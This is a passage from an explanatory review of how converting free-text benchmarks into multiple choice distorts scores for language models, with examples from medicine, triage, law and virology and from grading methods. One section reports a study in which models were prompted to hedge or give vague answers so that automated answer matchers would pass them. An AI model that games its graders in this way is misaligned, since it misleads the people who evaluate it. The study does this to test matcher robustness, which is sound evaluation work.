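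In the medical study, the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by an average of 13.4 points without the answer options. The formula predicts a lead of 13.4 × 0.75, or 10.05 points, with the options, and the actual lead was 10.1. The table breaks this down by provider, using the published accuracies on the same three exams.

| Provider | Lead without options | Predicted with options | Actual with options |
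|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen | 14.3 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 23.3 | 17.5 | 21.7 |
| Mistral | 15.9 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Google | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The average is so close to the prediction partly by luck. Four pairs are within half a point of it, but the Qwen and Meta pairs miss by more than four points in opposite directions, so their errors largely offset each other. The formula also leaves out the 19 points of the format gap that guessing doesn't explain. This extra gain leaves the lead between two models unchanged only if both gain equally. Meta's larger model gained about four points more than its smaller one. Qwen's smaller model gained more than the larger, probably because it reasoned at length only when it was shown the options.

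With four options, two models should therefore swap ranks when the weaker one's gain from the options exceeds the stronger one's by more than three-quarters of the free-text lead. For models 2 points apart in free text, a difference in gains of just over 1.5 points is enough, and differences of 4 points occur in the Qwen and Meta pairs.

A smaller lead may also take more questions to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/d², where p is now the average accuracy of the two models in the format used and d is the difference between them. For models near 50% in free text that guess blindly on questions they can't answer, a converted test needs about 3 times as many questions with two options, 1.7 times as many with four, and 1.2 times as many with ten. For the medical scores, the two formats needed similar numbers of questions to tell a typical larger model from a smaller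 one, because scores with options were so high that random variation shrank about as much as the leads did.

### A change that multiple choice largely misses

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then compare it with the original on a multiple-choice benchmark to check that it still works. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that check is reliable after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The main experiment removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with a method called WANDA, which keeps the weights that matter most on a sample of text.

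The model answered questions about short passages in nine languages, taken from the TyDiQA benchmark. Pruning harmed the languages very unequally. Free-text accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, which gave the researchers many failures to study. They used the same 200 questions per language in three formats:

- free text, where the model sees no options
- free text with the correct answer and three distractors listed in the prompt
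- continuation scoring of the same four options

They first selected the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in free text and by continuation scoring. After pruning, the model could no longer write the correct answer to some of these questions but still scored it highest of the four options. This happened for 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

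Pruning lowered accuracy less, on average, when the test format gave the model more help. Wen and colleagues expressed each drop as a share of the accuracy that the model could lose in that format. The share was 0.21 in free text, 0.10 with the options listed and 0.05 with continuation scoring. In plain accuracy, the free-text score fell from 46.9% to 37.8% and the continuation score from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing alone would shrink the 9.1-point free-text difference to 6.8 points, but the difference with continuation scoring was only 3.2 points (the two averages may cover slightly different sets of questions). On a multiple-choice leaderboard, the pruned model would rank just below the original.

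The lists helped only because they contained the answer. With the three distractors but not the correct option, the original model's accuracy was 42.2%, lower than with no list. Four unrelated options reduced it to 32.1%, while the full list raised it to 75.8%.

To find out what had happened to the lost answers, the researchers looked at the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. The model always chose the most likely token, so it never wrote an answer whose first token ranked second or lower. For questions that the pruned model still answered correctly only in multiple choice, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of about 152,000. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median was 17. Pruning had moved the answers in the first group a few places down the ranking without removing them.

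The pruned model often recovered the lost answers when it wasn't limited to greedy decoding. Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. The original model scored 57.0% and the pruned one 56.3%, which reduced the loss from 9.1 points to 0.7. Beam search, which tracks the five most promising answers at once, reduced it to 2.9 points. Of the 560 questions that the pruned model failed with greedy decoding, sampling recovered 30.2% and beam search 20.2%. Sampling recovered 59% of the failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where pruning may have removed more of the knowledge.

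These recovery rates are upper limits on what a user would get, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of ten attempts is right. Adding one worked example to the prompt is more practical. It cut the loss caused by pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. But the example also shows the model what kind of answer the grader expects, so some of the original loss may have come from the style of the answers.

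Strict grading could also explain part of it. The paper gives the example of a question about when explorers discovered the Azores. The original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century", which is true but less precise. The grading program looked for the reference answer inside the model's text, so it marked the second answer wrong. Matching by meaning might also reject that answer as too vague, but a reader would probably not say the model had failed. Having people grade a sample of the answers would show how many of the losses come from strict grading.

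Easy distractors don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers replaced them with the answers most similar in spelling to the correct one, the share of questions that survived only in multiple choice fell only from 27.2% to 26.5%. Choosing what to keep based on text in all nine languages raised accuracy in both formats but left the gap between them at about 44 points.

The effect also appeared in two other models, Mistral 7B Instruct (38.7% of questions) and Phi-3-mini (49.6%), and on a second reading benchmark. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, however, pruning hurt multiple choice at least as much as free text, so a converted test would have detected the damage. Phi-3-mini is also smaller than Qwen3-8B but showed the effect strongly, so size alone doesn't predict whether a multiple-choice test will miss the damage. The experiments cover only heavy pruning and short answers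 found in a passage. Someone who compresses a medical model by another method would have to test it in both formats, before and after compression, to know whether the effect occurs there too.

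## How does conversion fare in triage, law and other specialist fields?

Most of the comparisons so far used exam questions with short answers. Specialists also make judgements and write long arguments, and how well a multiple-choice letter can replace that work depends on the kind of answer they would naturally give.

Some tasks already end in a choice from fixed categories. In triage, for example, a nurse assigns each patient one of a few urgency levels. A multiple-choice test can use those levels as its options, so nobody has to write distractors. The levels are the same for every patient, so listing them reveals nothing about the case. However, a multiple-choice answer records only the level and omits any advice that would come with it, such as "go sooner if the pain returns".

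The answer to other tasks is a short fact, such as the name of a drug or a legal deadline. Multiple choice makes these answers easy to grade, but seeing the options can raise scores a lot, as it did on the medical licensing questions. Converting a legal opinion, like converting a treatment plan, requires breaking it into narrower questions that leave out the reasoning connecting them.

Triage should therefore be the easiest of these tasks to convert to multiple choice. It is also the subject of a 2026 dispute over whether forcing models to answer with a letter makes them look more dangerous than they are.

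### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, which ran the tool's first independent safety test.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, covering 30 scenarios. Each scenario appeared once with measurements such as blood tests and once with symptoms only. The researchers made 16 versions of every vignette by varying the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the model, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 answers.

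The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

It also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors' answer key. OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

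The percentage comes from 33 errors in 64 answers to four vignettes. The vignettes cover only worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors. The explanations often named the warning signs, then added that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health chose D all 128 times. Pooling the two sets lowers the under-triage rate to 17%, although OpenAI may have updated the model in the weeks between the two tests. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes, and sixteen versions of one vignette provide much less evidence than sixteen different patients would.

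Before publication, a journal reviewer questioned the forced letters and suggested letting the model answer openly, then mapping its answers to the four levels, since it might hedge if allowed to. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that forced letters made the scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation afterwards. They kept the format, tried no other prompts, and added to the paper's limitations that a single letter cannot capture hedged advice.

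### Did the letters cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (March 2026) that the format had produced much of the under-triage. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five other models on 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the models replied freely to a patient's message.

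The most striking result came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

Forcing the model to answer with a letter cannot fully explain its errors, even for asthma. In the same version of the paper, GPT-5.2 correctly chose D for all 16 of the original study's symptoms-only asthma prompts, which also force a letter. Its failure on the other description of asthma must therefore also depend on the wording.

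A later version of the paper adds a larger experiment and no longer supports free text in general. The experiment used the original study's 60 vignettes and six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, kept all the medical facts, and varied the wording and the answer format separately. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

| Wording | Forced letter | Free text |
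|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Natural messages with free-text answers scored 3.1 points below the exam format here, after scoring 6.4 points above it in the first experiment. Scores were highest when the model received a natural message but had to answer with a letter. This beat free text on the same messages by 5.7 points, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00014). With the original wording, the answer format made no clear difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage and narrowed the paper's title.

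They give three reasons for the reversal. First, the scenarios in the March experiment were sparse, and some of the messages left out measurements. Second, that experiment removed the answer format and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) together, so it could not separate their effects. Third, and most important in their view, a judge has to reduce each free-text answer to one of four levels, while a program reads a letter directly.

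The judging step can explain why free text scored lower in the later experiment, but not why the result changed direction, because the March experiment also used judges for free text and read multiple-choice letters directly. Changes in the cases, models and instructions are more likely causes. The later experiment is the better guide to the effect of format because it changed one thing at a time and used vignettes written by doctors.

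### The same emergencies in different formats

The choice of format matters most for the four vignettes behind the 51.6%. The table shows how many of 12 answers, two from each of the six models, recommended the emergency room. It gives both counts where the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
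| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The same six models therefore produce either roughly the rate in the original headline or a third of it, depending on the answer format. Free text gives the higher rate here, the reverse of the March asthma test.

Every free-text answer that the judges scored below D received a C. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no test was available. The judges were told to score the main recommendation, so they scored "be seen today" as C, although C allows a wait of up to 48 hours. A doctor reviewed two of the answers to the symptoms-only emergencies and thought that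 both were safe and that C was the appropriate level, but two answers are too few to show that the rest were safe.

The advice itself may have differed between formats, since the models wrote a new response in each one and having to pick a letter may have made them more cautious. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

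The answer key is also questionable. The symptoms-only vignettes use the same key as the versions with measurements, but removing a measurement can change what a sensible doctor would recommend. The reviewing doctor did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. Anyone who shortens a stem during conversion therefore needs an expert to recheck the answer.

### Twelve models, two formats

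*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger comparison that combines five public collections of patient messages and vignettes and uses the same four levels. Twelve models answered 527 clear cases twice, once by choosing a letter and once in conversation, where GPT-4.1 judged which level each reply conveyed. The table gives averages calculated from the twelve models' published results.

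| Result | Letter | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Too urgent | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Not urgent enough | 11.5% | 23.8% |

Average accuracy hardly differs between the two formats, but the kinds of errors do. All twelve models under-triaged more and over-triaged less in conversation. When the two formats led to different triage levels for the same case, the conversation gave the less urgent level 91% of the time. In emergencies, the models often opened with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to the emergency room only later.

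The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.7 came first when models answered with letters, at 85.3%, but sixth in conversation, at 71.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth place to first. A developer who chose a model for a health chatbot from the letter scores alone could pick the wrong one.

Part of the increase in under-triage may come from GPT-4.1's judging. Two people labelled 132 replies, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 75% to 84% of the time, while they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random errors would not push all twelve models in the same direction, but giving too much weight to a reply's mild opening could. The mix of cases also matters, because about half of the clear cases are emergencies, where the only possible error is under-triage. Conversation did better on the two less urgent levels and worse on the two more urgent ones, so it could do better overall on a benchmark with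 fewer emergencies.

### Looking inside three smaller models

The effect of answer letters also varies among smaller models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on the 60 vignettes, rewritten as patients' messages.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |
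| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |

The smallest model, with 4B parameters, scored lower when it answered with a letter than when it answered in free text. The other two scored higher with letters, although the difference for Qwen could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The 4B model did better in free text on 14 cases and worse on one. In those 14, the letter it chose was B, a visit within weeks, when the key required C, a visit within two days.

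When the researchers assigned the levels to the letters in all 23 other ways, the model tended to choose the same level even when its letter changed, so it was not simply favouring the letter B. Its accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The usual order, from mildest at A to most urgent at D, had somehow made it choose too low a level. Shuffling made little difference to the larger Gemma model or to Qwen.

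The researchers then looked for the point inside the models where the two formats diverge. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a case is an emergency. Over the text of the case, the probes reached an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the letter format, AUC at the last position before the answer was 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen.

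The researchers conclude that the measured differences between formats appear near answer selection, not while the model reads the case. The similarity over the case text is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the instruction to choose a letter came after the case. These models read from left to right, so the instruction could not have affected how they processed the case. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. The probes lost about as much accuracy before free-text answers as before multiple-choice answers, so a loss of information about urgency can't by itself explain why the formats differ.

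Other measurements fit the researchers' account. Just before the model gave its answer letter, the most active internal features mostly responded to the multiple-choice instructions, and the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive. But when the researchers altered format-related features in the 4B model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The study therefore shows where the activations differ but has not found the cause.

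### Answers that fit no letter

A doctor who lacks a patient's blood-pressure reading might tell them to go to the emergency room if the reading is above 180/120, visit a clinic the same day if the upper number is between 140 and 180, and otherwise book a review within two weeks. Gemma 12B gave answers of this kind. This example covers three of the four triage levels, and the right level depends on a reading the model doesn't have.

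In the later triage experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the six models' 720 free-text answers were conditional, meaning that they made more urgent care depend on missing information. The model asked the patient at least one question in 37% of the answers. These are rough counts from a keyword search. The rate of conditional answers was also 60% when the models saw the original wording without the letter instructions, so the patient-style messages did not cause them.

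For the three smaller models, the judges could use a fifth label, "deferred", when an answer did not commit to a level. Both judges applied it to four of Gemma 12B's 60 answers, two of Qwen's and none of Gemma 4B's. All four Gemma 12B answers had counted as correct under the four-letter scoring, so deferral did not lower its free-text score. A doctor considered three of the four clinically appropriate. The judges labelled far fewer answers "deferred" than the keyword search found, partly because many conditional answers also contain a main recommendation.

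Multiple-choice tests and free-text tests that allow a single reply share a more basic limitation. They end the conversation after one answer, whereas a real patient could check their glucose and report back if asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing such exchanges with patient replies written in advance, so that every model that asks a question gets the same information.

Experts sometimes can't agree on one triage level, so Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of their vignettes. Where both C and D counted as correct, ChatGPT Health was right in 99.5% of 384 answers. This is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that always chose C would have scored 100%.

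Linzmayer and colleagues excluded 217 ambiguous cases from the accuracy score and compared the spread of each model's answers on them with the spread of five doctors' ratings. No model matched the doctors closely, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. On 20 of the most disputed cases, another doctor agreed with the panel's median rating only six times. An answer key that allows one correct letter per case would count that disagreement between doctors as model error.

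### Law exams in both formats

Legal questions often call for a reasoned written answer. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, in English and German. It has 2,841 open questions, with reference answers averaging about 250 words, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions.

Three language models graded the open answers against the professors' answers, and the lowest of the three grades counted. GPT-5 scored highest with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4, GPT-4.1 with 57.5 and Llama 3.1 8B with 10.0. On the four-option multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 got 62.7% right and GPT-4.1 got 54.4%. Comparing a model's two scores does not isolate the effect of format, because the two formats use different questions and only the open answers can earn partial credit.

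The rankings can still be compared, with some caution. Twelve models have published scores on both the open questions and a version with 16 options, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.71. Gemma 3 12B scores higher than GPT-5 nano on the open questions (41.3 against 27.3) but lower on the 16-option items (14.9% against 28.9%). The differences in format and questions, as well as the grading, could all contribute to reversals like this one.

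The graders were told to penalise invented or incorrect references to statutes, which Fan and colleagues found in the models' answers. A test that records only a letter would miss them. But legal prose is hard to grade, even for lawyers. When three legal experts marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, their marks differed by almost two points on average. For each expert, the combined model grade was closer than that expert's mark to the average of the other two in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases.

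### How four options can hide a lack of legal knowledge

Fan and colleagues built the multiple-choice items from exam questions that list several legal statements and ask which are correct. Each option is a combination, such as "statements 1 and 3". Five statements give 32 combinations, so the researchers could offer 4, 8, 16 or all 32 as options without writing any distractors. They tested seven models on 385 of these questions.

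| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |
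| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

After the usual correction for guessing, Gemini scores 58% with four options and 34% with 32, so guessing explains only part of the fall. A model can also eliminate options here by knowing a single statement.

Suppose a model always judges two of the five statements correctly and guesses the other three at random. If all 32 combinations are listed, eight fit the two statements it gets right, so it picks the correct one 12.5% of the time. If only four options are listed, with the three wrong ones drawn at random, those two statements usually eliminate most or all of the wrong options. The model would then be right about 70% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini was.

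The 32-option version is a stricter test of the same legal knowledge. If a model's errors on the five statements were independent, Gemini's 35.6% would correspond to judging about 81% of individual statements correctly, and DeepSeek-V3's 16.0% to about 69%. DeepSeek-V3 ranks third with four options, scoring about as well as GPT-4.1, but falls to last with 32 options, ten points behind it.

The benchmark also shows two risks of conversion. The researchers made its 4,696 items from only 761 original questions by drawing many different sets of statements from them. Items that share statements are not independent, so the benchmark provides less evidence than its size suggests. Models also did significantly worse on the 16-option items when the question asked which statements were incorrect, so negative phrasing adds a difficulty that has little to do with the law.

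### Several correct answers in virology

Another way to handle questions with several correct statements is to let the model select any number of statements. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, offers a format like this with four to ten statements per question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results in this format for the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images. The model gets credit only if its selection matches the key exactly.

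Allowing multiple correct options suits practical work, where an experiment may have failed for more than one reason. It would also fix the spironolactone question, since hyperkalaemia and hyponatraemia could both be listed and both count as correct. A program can still grade the answers.

Guessing rarely succeeds in this format. A model that accepted or rejected each statement at random would get 6.3% of questions right with four statements and 0.1% with ten. But the format gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement ones. A low score may therefore reflect long lists as much as weak knowledge, and scores from benchmarks with different numbers of statements are not comparable.

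Comparisons with human experts also need care. In a related test on human pathogens, according to the same report, the experts were scored on subsets of questions chosen for each of them, while the models answered the full set.

### Questions made from a field's own documents

Some fields have no bank of exam questions but do have textbooks, guidelines or statutes that a language model can turn into a test. Each reference answer then comes from a known passage, so an expert can check it quickly and update it when a guideline changes. Short facts are easiest to extract. A question about how to weigh two conflicting passages would again need a reasoned answer.

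If the same model also writes the options, their wording may give away the answer, as it seems to have done in the fictional-organ exam and the YourBench copy of MMLU. Checking each option against the source document would not reveal such clues.

A tester can avoid distractors by removing a technical term from a sentence in the document and measuring how much probability the model gives to the missing word. This takes little computation and no grading. But on trivia questions, the probability of the correct answer alone predicted free-text accuracy poorly, so a team should check this score against free-text answers from the same field before using it to compare models.

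## When should free text be kept, and how can a converted test be checked?

When every question has a short reference answer, a second language model can now do most of the grading, so a team can often keep free-text answers. A team that converts to multiple choice anyway can test a sample of the questions in both formats to see how well the multiple-choice results match the free-text results.

### How answer matching works

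Chandak and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Keep only questions that make sense without options and have one correct answer.
2. Give the tested model the bare question. It may reason first, but it must mark its final answer with tags.
3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer and the final answer.
4. Have the matcher return 1 if the answer covers everything in the reference answer, in any wording, and 0 if it doesn't.

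The share of 1s is the model's accuracy. The matcher is instructed in its prompt to assess only whether the answer matches, not whether it is correct.

An LLM judge receives the question and the answer but no reference answer, so grading requires knowledge of the subject. For the spironolactone item, a matcher only has to recognise "high potassium" as hyperkalaemia, while judging the answer requires knowledge of what the drug does. Judges tend to accept too many answers. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

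A judge can still be the better choice when a question has countless correct answers. Suppose the task is to draw a network in which the shortest path between two points has five links. Measuring the path in any proposed network is easy, but a matcher would need a list of every valid network.

### Agreement question by question

Two scoring methods can report the same accuracy and still disagree about which questions the model got right. Chandak and colleagues therefore measured item-level agreement with Scott's pi (π), which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but a different value for chance agreement:

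e = m² + (1 − m)²

Here m is the average of the accuracies that the two methods give. At the same level of agreement, kappa is higher when those accuracies differ more, which would make a lenient grader look better than it is.

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. A program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions supplied the true grades.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the true grade (π) |
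|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Continuation scoring | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at those accuracies means that the verdicts differed on about 28% of the questions. The accuracies were similar because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. By the same kind of calculation, ordinary multiple choice gave a different verdict from the true grade on about a third of the questions.

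The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last three methods. Matchers and judges graded the same text as the checking program, whereas the option-based methods needed new output from the tested model, which varies from run to run. Continuation scoring also gave the model no chance to work through the problem. But random variation can't explain most of the result for multiple choice, because the disagreements were mostly in its favour.

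For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two of the researchers graded about 800 answers per benchmark from four models. On the questions they both considered suitable, matching by DeepSeek V3 or a recent Llama model agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Matching by Qwen3 4B agreed almost as well. Agreement was lower for the judges and lowest for multiple choice.

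These results may not apply to every specialist field, because screening for questions with a single specific answer removed many in law, psychology and history. The human graders also worked from the benchmark's reference answers, so they and the matchers could both miss an error in those answers.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, found similar inconsistency with a larger set of questions. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each, and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved 76.7% of the test items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Guessing inflates the first figure, since a model that guessed at random would solve half of the true-or-false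 versions. The second figure is stronger evidence of inconsistency, although it could not have exceeded 26.6%, the share of items the model solved as open questions.

### Several right answers, vague answers and biased graders

Chandak and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions with one correct answer. For other questions, the benchmark needs a list of every acceptable answer.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a more forgiving method called FactForm. The grader receives a list of reference answers and a factual note, then fills in a form with fixed fields that record whether the answer is equivalent to a reference, less specific, partly complete or different. An answer that matches a reference gets its initial credit without using the note. For other answers, the form has separate fields for support from the note and from the grader's own knowledge,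 so a correct answer missing from the list, such as "hyponatraemia" for the spironolactone item, could still earn credit. A serious error cuts the form's score to a quarter of its value, even if the answer matches a reference.

The same study warns against letting a grader reply "cannot judge". Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so leaving them out would make a model look worse than it is.

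A model might also fool the matcher by being vague or giving several answers. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this by prompting two models to hedge when unsure. One question was how the spectral wavelengths of doubly ionised lithium compare with those of hydrogen. The plain answer was that they are one-ninth as long, while the hedged answer was that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number".

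On GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of questions when the matcher answered yes or no. When the matcher gave a score from 0 to 1, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, counting any rise of at least one-tenth. Average scores mostly fell, because hedging also lowered the scores of good answers. Padding an answer with extra words didn't help either. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, a small matcher that passed every answer in some sets.

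This is good evidence that simple tricks don't work, but the researchers used fixed instructions and did not search for wording that would fool a particular matcher. They also used a different matching prompt from Chandak and colleagues, who told the matcher to accept extra correct answers but not to assess correctness. With that prompt, "hyperkalaemia or hypokalaemia" might pass. A team can prevent this by asking for one final answer and failing any response that gives two.

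Matchers seem less likely than judges to favour their own answers, but several graders can make the same mistake. The three models that graded news answers for Suzgun and colleagues rarely disagreed, but no human had checked their verdicts. People should grade a sample without seeing the matcher's verdicts, and the sample should include plenty of rejected answers. If they find no errors in 100 rejections, the true error rate among rejections is probably below 3%.

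### Using rules for most of the grading

Some free text doesn't need a language model to grade it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, built a system called ReVeL that converts multiple-choice questions into other formats and uses fixed rules wherever possible. It sorts the questions into four groups:

- **Numbers.** The new question specifies the unit and layout, such as "two numbers separated by a comma", and a program compares the values.
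- **Keywords.** A language model lists acceptable synonyms for a name or date, and a program looks for them.
- **Questions that depend on their options.** The tested model marks each option true or false.
- **Short open answers.** A language model grades these.

For example, "Goya created this work while" makes no sense without its options. ReVeL rewrites it to ask what professional position Goya held at the time, and a language model grades the answer.

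Rules can grade 72% to 96% of the rewritten items, depending on the benchmark. The top figure, for the science benchmark EMMA, is less impressive because half of its items are lists of true-or-false statements, which still show the tested model all the options.

ReVeL graded 98.5% of 600 sampled responses correctly, compared with 97.3% when GPT-4.1 mini graded everything, a difference of about seven responses. On one of the four benchmarks, MMMU, ReVeL did slightly worse because it rejected more correct answers. A list of synonyms can omit valid answers, which is a milder version of the problem with exact matching.

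The same sorting would help a team that starts with a free-text benchmark. Rules could grade doses, dates and section numbers, and a matcher could grade diagnoses. The team would then need distractors only for the remaining questions, if at all.

### Improving multiple choice

In their 2025 critique of multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues call for tests in which models write and explain their answers. Where multiple choice is still useful, they recommend three practices from education: rubrics for writing questions, scoring that discourages guessing, and item response theory.

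A common way to discourage guessing is to deduct 1/(K − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer on a question with K options, so that a blind guess scores zero on average. If the model has to answer every question, this gives the same result as the usual correction for guessing. The deduction has an added benefit only if the model may leave a question blank and the prompt explains the penalty.

Item response theory uses many models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A team can then drop questions that every model gets right and look for harder ones. But a question that separates models well by their skill at choosing among options can still be a poor predictor of how well they would answer in free text.

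Writing the questions well may matter most. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues found that ten models scored lower on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing. They consider these errors more urgent to fix than leaked questions or shortcuts that let models answer from the choices alone. This doesn't prove that bad writing lowered the scores, since difficult questions may also be harder to write well.

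### Checking the options without the questions

A quick first check on a converted benchmark is to show a strong model only the options, without the question stems, and compare its accuracy with what random guessing would give. On 1,000 four-option items, a model that guesses at random will score between 22.3% and 27.7% about 95% of the time, so a score of 35% is very unlikely to be luck.

Prompting can miss clues that a trained classifier would find, as it did with GoldenSwag, so training a classifier on the options is a more thorough check. A team that used distractors from several sources should check each source separately, because one writing model may have produced most of the clues.

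Even if a model scores low in this check, the options may still help it when it can see the question. Measuring how much they help requires a comparison with free text.

### Asking the same questions in both formats

How much that helps is hard to predict. Liu, Li and colleagues converted SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with free-text answers, to multiple choice by adding five distractors to each question.

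| Model | Free text | Expected from guessing | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 58% | 77% |

The models rank in the same order in both formats, but the last column alone does not show that Qwen knew almost none of the answers. A team that needs to know how often a model will write the right answer has to test at least some questions in free text.

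To check a converted test, the tester draws a random subset of the converted items before looking at any scores. Each model answers the subset in both formats, with the same reasoning settings and output limit. Experts grade the free-text answers, or use a matcher that experts have already checked. The table shows invented results for one model on 300 items.

| | Free text right | Free text wrong | Total |
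|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter right** | 150 | 75 | 225 |
| **Letter wrong** | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| **Total** | 165 | 135 | 300 |

The model scores 75% with options and 55% without, so the format gap is 20 points. Only the 90 items with different verdicts contribute to it. If b is the number of items that the model got right only with options, c the number it got right only in free text, and n the size of the subset, then

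gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The standard error is 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 26 points. If the tester had used different questions for each format, the interval would have been wider, about 12.5 to 27.5 points.

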